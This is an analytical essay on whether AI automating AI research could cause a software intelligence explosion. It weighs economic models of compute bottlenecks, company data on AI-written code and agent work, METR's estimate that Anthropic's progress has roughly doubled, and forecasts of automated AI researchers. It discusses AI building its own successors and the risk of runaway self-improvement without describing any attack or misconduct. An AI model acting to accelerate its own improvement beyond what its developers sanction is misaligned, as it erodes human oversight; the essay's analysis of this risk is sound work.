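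The data can't show which approach is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company always spent a third as much on it as on training. They acknowledge that this especially weakens the second approach, because it fixes the number of large experiments in advance. Their headcounts also include sales and operations staff. The two results are more useful for showing that the disagreement depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments.

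Ho and Whitfill also consider the middle case, an elasticity of exactly 1. Research then has no maximum speed, but labour accounts for only part of research effort. OpenAI's spending suggests that compute accounts for about two-thirds, so with compute fixed, r would fall to a third of its estimated value, which would put all their estimates below 1. Davidson and Houlden cut r by only a quarter for the same problem. Cutting it by two-thirds would have made their final figure about 0.5 instead of 1.2.

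### The skeptics and Davidson's replies

In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that the need to run experiments will hold AI researchers back. They accept that a software explosion would be about as likely as not if research needed only labour. But they point out that experiment compute and software efficiency have both grown about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that software progress depends on compute. The elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing is about 0.7. If the value is similar in AI research, they think an explosion would fizzle out before software became ten times more efficient. They also note that programmers have automated much of their own work without setting off an explosion in research. thezvi's *You Better Mechanize* discusses Mechanize, the start-up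 Erdil and Barnett founded with Tamay Besiroglu to build virtual work environments.

Davidson responded in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He calculates that an elasticity of about 0.7 would limit software progress to six times its present speed, even with an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. He finds that limit implausibly low, since such researchers could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and remove waste throughout the system. The limit is also very sensitive to the elasticity. It rises to 32 times at 0.83 and about 1,000 times at 0.91, and studies of manufacturing can't determine the elasticity for AI research that precisely.

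Davidson also doubts that the manufacturing figure applies. Economists usually estimate it from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an explosion would increase labour by several factors of ten. Over longer periods, firms find new ways of working that use whatever is abundant, and fast-thinking AIs might do so within weeks. Manufacturing data also concern the number of workers rather than their intelligence. When forecasters asked eight AI researchers how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company became as good as its best one, the median answer was six times.

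Davidson also replies that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more of them. Whitfill and Wu's second approach excludes this benefit because better algorithms also allow more capable models to be trained, and a realistic test then has to keep up with those models. Davidson answers that the number of such tests the world had enough compute to run fell over the previous decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. If large tests were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it did not.

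This is a good argument against the most extreme version of the bottleneck, but it doesn't show that small experiments are enough. The number of researchers rose quickly over the same decade, and growing compute may have produced some of the measured progress. Davidson himself gives only a 10–40% chance that effective compute for training would grow at least 100,000-fold within a year on fixed hardware. He expects a compute bottleneck to matter mostly later, after the workforce has grown enormously.

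### How long does each round take?

If r stays above 1, the model predicts that software efficiency will become infinite within a finite time. In Chan and colleagues' example, this happens after 19 months, with an unlimited number of doublings fitting into that period. Nobody expects this, because software has limits. As Ord argues, the equation also treats improvement as continuous, when it comes in rounds because an AI has to develop a better AI and put it to work before the better one can contribute.

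Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If a round always takes at least a week, there are at most 52 rounds in a year, and since each adds only a finite amount, the total stays finite however large the gains become. Growth can approach a vertical asymptote only if the rounds shrink towards zero fast enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time. Rounds of a year, six months, three months and so on would all fit into two years. But if the rounds take a year, then a half, a third, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no asymptote.

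Training is the most obvious obstacle to short rounds. A large training run can take three months or more, while the third doubling in Chan and colleagues' example takes only 2.6 months. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, suggests using some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs, which would leave less for making AI more capable. Companies could also keep improving an existing model through post-training, though nobody knows how far that would go. When Davidson and Houlden accounted for retraining in their simulation, the chance of three years' progress in one year stayed at about 57%.

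Ord thinks growth might speed up as AI takes over from people, settle at a fast exponential rate once rounds of improvement can get no shorter, and level off near the limits of software. That would still be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, a decade of progress would take a year.

### Which experiments could settle it?

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have learned most of what they can from historical data, and propose controlled experiments instead. One is to give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare the improvements they find. If those with a tenth of the compute did nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips would be much less of an obstacle. The evidence so far is mostly opinion. AI researchers interviewed for the forecast *AI 2027* guessed that they would progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of the compute.

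Another proposal is to test whether algorithms developed in small training runs still help in large ones, which is directly relevant to the difference between Whitfill and Wu's two results. Ho and Whitfill also want to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms, as Patel and Han have since done for small models.

The most informative tests would need as much compute as the largest training runs, so few organisations outside the leading AI companies could run them. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments consider requiring those companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. With those figures, economists could estimate r without relying on counts of academic papers.

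## Is AI already speeding up AI research enough to set this off?

AI is already speeding up AI research. The best outside estimate is that Anthropic now improves its Claude models about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. That alone would not amount to a software intelligence explosion, because progress could double in speed once and then stay at that speed. Governments don't yet require the reporting that Chan and colleagues propose, so most of the evidence comes from the companies. Much of it concerns how much work AI systems do rather than how far that work advances research.

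### What the companies report

Chan and colleagues report that AI wrote only a few per cent of the code Anthropic approved in January 2025 but over 80% by May 2026. Each engineer also merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But writing code is only part of building a model. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides the work into engineering, which includes writing code and overseeing training, and research, which involves deciding what to do. If researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments and waiting for results, an AI that writes nearly all the code may save them little time.

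A more informative Anthropic figure is the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision, which rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If this relieved staff of 26% of their work and changed nothing else, they could do about 1.35 times as much. The true gain could be larger, since AI also helps with the other 74%. In Anthropic's own comparison of research decisions, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

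OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks. By mid-August, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth of users used more than $7,000. OpenAI also announced that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

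But an agent's hour may be worth much less than a person's. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and judge the results, and very little of what the agents write is high-level planning. In over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, a person had to step in at least once. Researchers ran more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had far more compute. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

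In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute used for internal coding, meaning compute for running AI models that write code, had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. If it started at 0.1%, it had reached only 10%. The growth shows that OpenAI found this use of its chips increasingly valuable, but not how large a part of its research AI coding has become.

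### How much more do researchers get done?

Companies also ask their staff how much AI helps. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd reports that in February 2026 the median Anthropic researcher claimed to be twice as productive with Claude Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, the average answer was four times. Todd doubts the gains were this large because the survey was informal and attracted the heaviest users. He reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, put the true gain at about 1.6 times. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and also found the staff survey weak evidence, criticising its small sample, framing and coarse questions (METR, 2026).

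Technical workers in a wider survey by METR (2026) reported that AI had multiplied the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2, and their speed by 3. They estimated that the multiplier for value had been 1.3 in March 2025 and expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew that an earlier METR test had found such estimates to be too high.

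In that test, a randomised trial in 2025, experienced open-source programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. When METR ran a follow-up, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. The study therefore missed tasks on which AI probably helped most, and METR (2026) considers its newer estimate a likely lower bound on the speedup. The original trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, but it tested the tools of early 2025, so it can't show how much the models of late 2026 help.

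A July 2026 analysis by METR (2026) avoids asking people and starts from Anthropic's eightfold rise in code output. When AI makes coding cheaper, researchers write more code, but the rest of their work takes as long as before. In the simplest version of the calculation, the overall speedup is

U = M^β

Here M is the factor by which code output has grown, and β is the share of working time that coding took before AI. If M is 8, someone who used to spend half their time coding becomes about 2.8 times as productive, and someone who spent a quarter of it becomes about 1.7 times as productive. This result hardly depends on how readily researchers can swap other work for coding, but it assumes the extra code is as useful as the old.

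Even if researchers worked four times as fast, progress would speed up by less, because experiments also need compute. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast to double the overall pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling it would take about ten times the gain it had observed, or roughly a 40-fold speedup. Greenblatt thinks a 40-fold speedup would do much more than double progress. This disagreement matters more than the difference between the surveys, and measuring progress directly would avoid it.

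### What METR found at Anthropic

Between August and October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They tracked Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Their main result, reported in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

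Other ways of analysing the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9 times. The figure falls to 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores are too low, or because other companies tune their models more closely to the tests. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guesses that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have made progress roughly 1.7 times as fast.

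An earlier acceleration is a reason to be cautious about that attribution. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, around the time that companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. A new method can therefore double the speed of progress. But METR's baseline begins in March 2024, so the doubling it found is in addition to the earlier one.

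The public also can't check METR's reasoning. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that the analysis of bottlenecks was also redacted. Mowshowitz also notes that the data on public models alone are consistent with a single jump when Mythos arrived and no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models makes that explanation less plausible.

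Anthropic had been more cautious in August, when it said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic called it plausible that the speedup had passed a factor of 2, although its central estimate was slightly lower. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

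### Would the acceleration sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI must help researchers before progress accelerates without more chips or staff. They measured AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. In past models, doubling training compute raised the score by about 4.5 points, and they assumed that doubling software efficiency does the same. They set r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research inputs double, at 1, because both had been growing about threefold a year. Progress then accelerates only if each doubling of software efficiency more than doubles research productivity, which requires each point on the index to raise productivity by about 15%.

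Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that range, each point added about 9% to their productivity, well short of 15%. Cunningham's team thinks even 9% is probably too high, because staff tend to overestimate the benefit and labour is only one input to research. But the team also thinks the gain per point is rising, so it doesn't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

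The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions, as some arithmetic that is not in their paper shows. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess, and research inputs grow as before, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if AI has only doubled researchers' productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is below both this threshold and the original 15%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before, because the companies now use much more AI for coding. If inputs also grew tenfold a year, the threshold would return to 15%.

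An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. If productivity doubled over the last four points alone, each of those points raised it by about 19%, enough to pass the original threshold. So the answer can depend on assumptions that nobody outside the companies can check.

The paper also describes a way to estimate the gain from budgets. If companies divide their research spending efficiently, the gain per point equals the share spent on running AI researchers, multiplied by a factor of roughly 0.15 to 0.3. A gain of 15% would then require companies to spend half of their research budgets on running AI researchers if the factor is 0.3, and their entire research budgets if it is 0.15. The factor comes from older models, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the share.

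They therefore ask companies to publish how quickly their algorithms become more efficient, along with the training compute of models released since 2024. Like Chan and colleagues, they want to know how companies divide their research budgets, and they also ask what share of technical advances AI produces. Randomised trials could measure how much researchers gain from a more capable model. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

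### What do forecasters expect?

Most of the well-known forecasts predate METR's measurement. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automated researchers could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. The AI Futures Project described a similar acceleration in its scenario *AI 2027*. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports predictions on this question from experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group, asked thousands of AI researchers the broader question of when machines would outperform people at every task.

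| Forecaster | Date | Forecast | Later revision or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey | 2023 | Even chance by 2047 that machines outperform people at every task | The 2022 survey had given 2060 |
| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job is plausible by 2027 | Still open |
| *AI 2027* | April 2025 | Superhuman coders in early 2027, automated AI research later that year | Its authors later moved automated coding to the early 2030s; by November 2026, Mowshowitz judged progress several months ahead of the scenario |
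| METR panel | August 2025 | Chance that effective compute grows three times as fast by 2029: experts 20%, superforecasters 8% | Still open |
| Jack Clark, Anthropic | May 2026 | 60% chance by the end of 2028 of AI that could build its successor by itself | Still open |
| Greenblatt | Before November 2026 | AI progress 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast in 2026 | METR's estimate for Anthropic is higher |
| Todd | November 2026 | Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year | Still open |

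Critics of *AI 2027* mainly objected to the curve behind its dates. The blogger titotal argued in 2025 that one version of the curve assumed its conclusion. In that version, each doubling of the length of task that AI can complete takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, task length grows without limit within 45 months, however short the tasks are at the start. This is a good objection to the model. Chan and colleagues estimate that doublings have sped up, from about seven months at first to about three months since 2024, but one change of pace doesn't show that each doubling will be shorter than the last.

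Leaders of the AI companies mostly expect automated research soon. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though it says it does "not yet know how to safely get all the way" to full self-improvement. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in September 2026 that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and called on the industry to slow down. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2025 that an automated researcher was a few years away. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by people at Google DeepMind, is less definite. It says that progress might continue to accelerate but that nobody knows when obstacles will slow it.

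All three companies have a commercial interest in these expectations, because investors rather than customers fund much of what AI companies spend, and the prospect of self-improving AI makes a company look more valuable. Amodei's call to slow down is harder to explain by commercial interest, although a slowdown could also help a company that is already ahead. The measurements deserve more weight than the companies' statements, especially where outsiders have had access to the data.

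### Do gains on checkable tasks carry over?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI would change society at a pace people could adapt to, much as the internet did. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they and Rishi Bommasani expect rapid improvement and take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They think faster progress on the first kind may not bring equal progress on the second.

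This is a fair limit on METR's finding, since its estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI gives a similar warning about the 2024 acceleration. But much of AI research has answers that can be checked, because researchers can measure whether a change makes training more efficient. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could therefore speed up its own development without improving nearly as fast at most other work.

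The open-ended parts of research could still stop such a loop, because whatever AI can't improve eventually limits the whole process. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall, unless AI also learned to do those parts.

METR has tested AI on the NanoGPT speedrun, an easily checked research task in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder reports that 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a recent record, and they made only small gains. But $10,000 of human work would have produced only about a 4% improvement, based on METR's estimate that human contributors needed about $2,500 worth of work for each 1%. The test also predates GPT-6.
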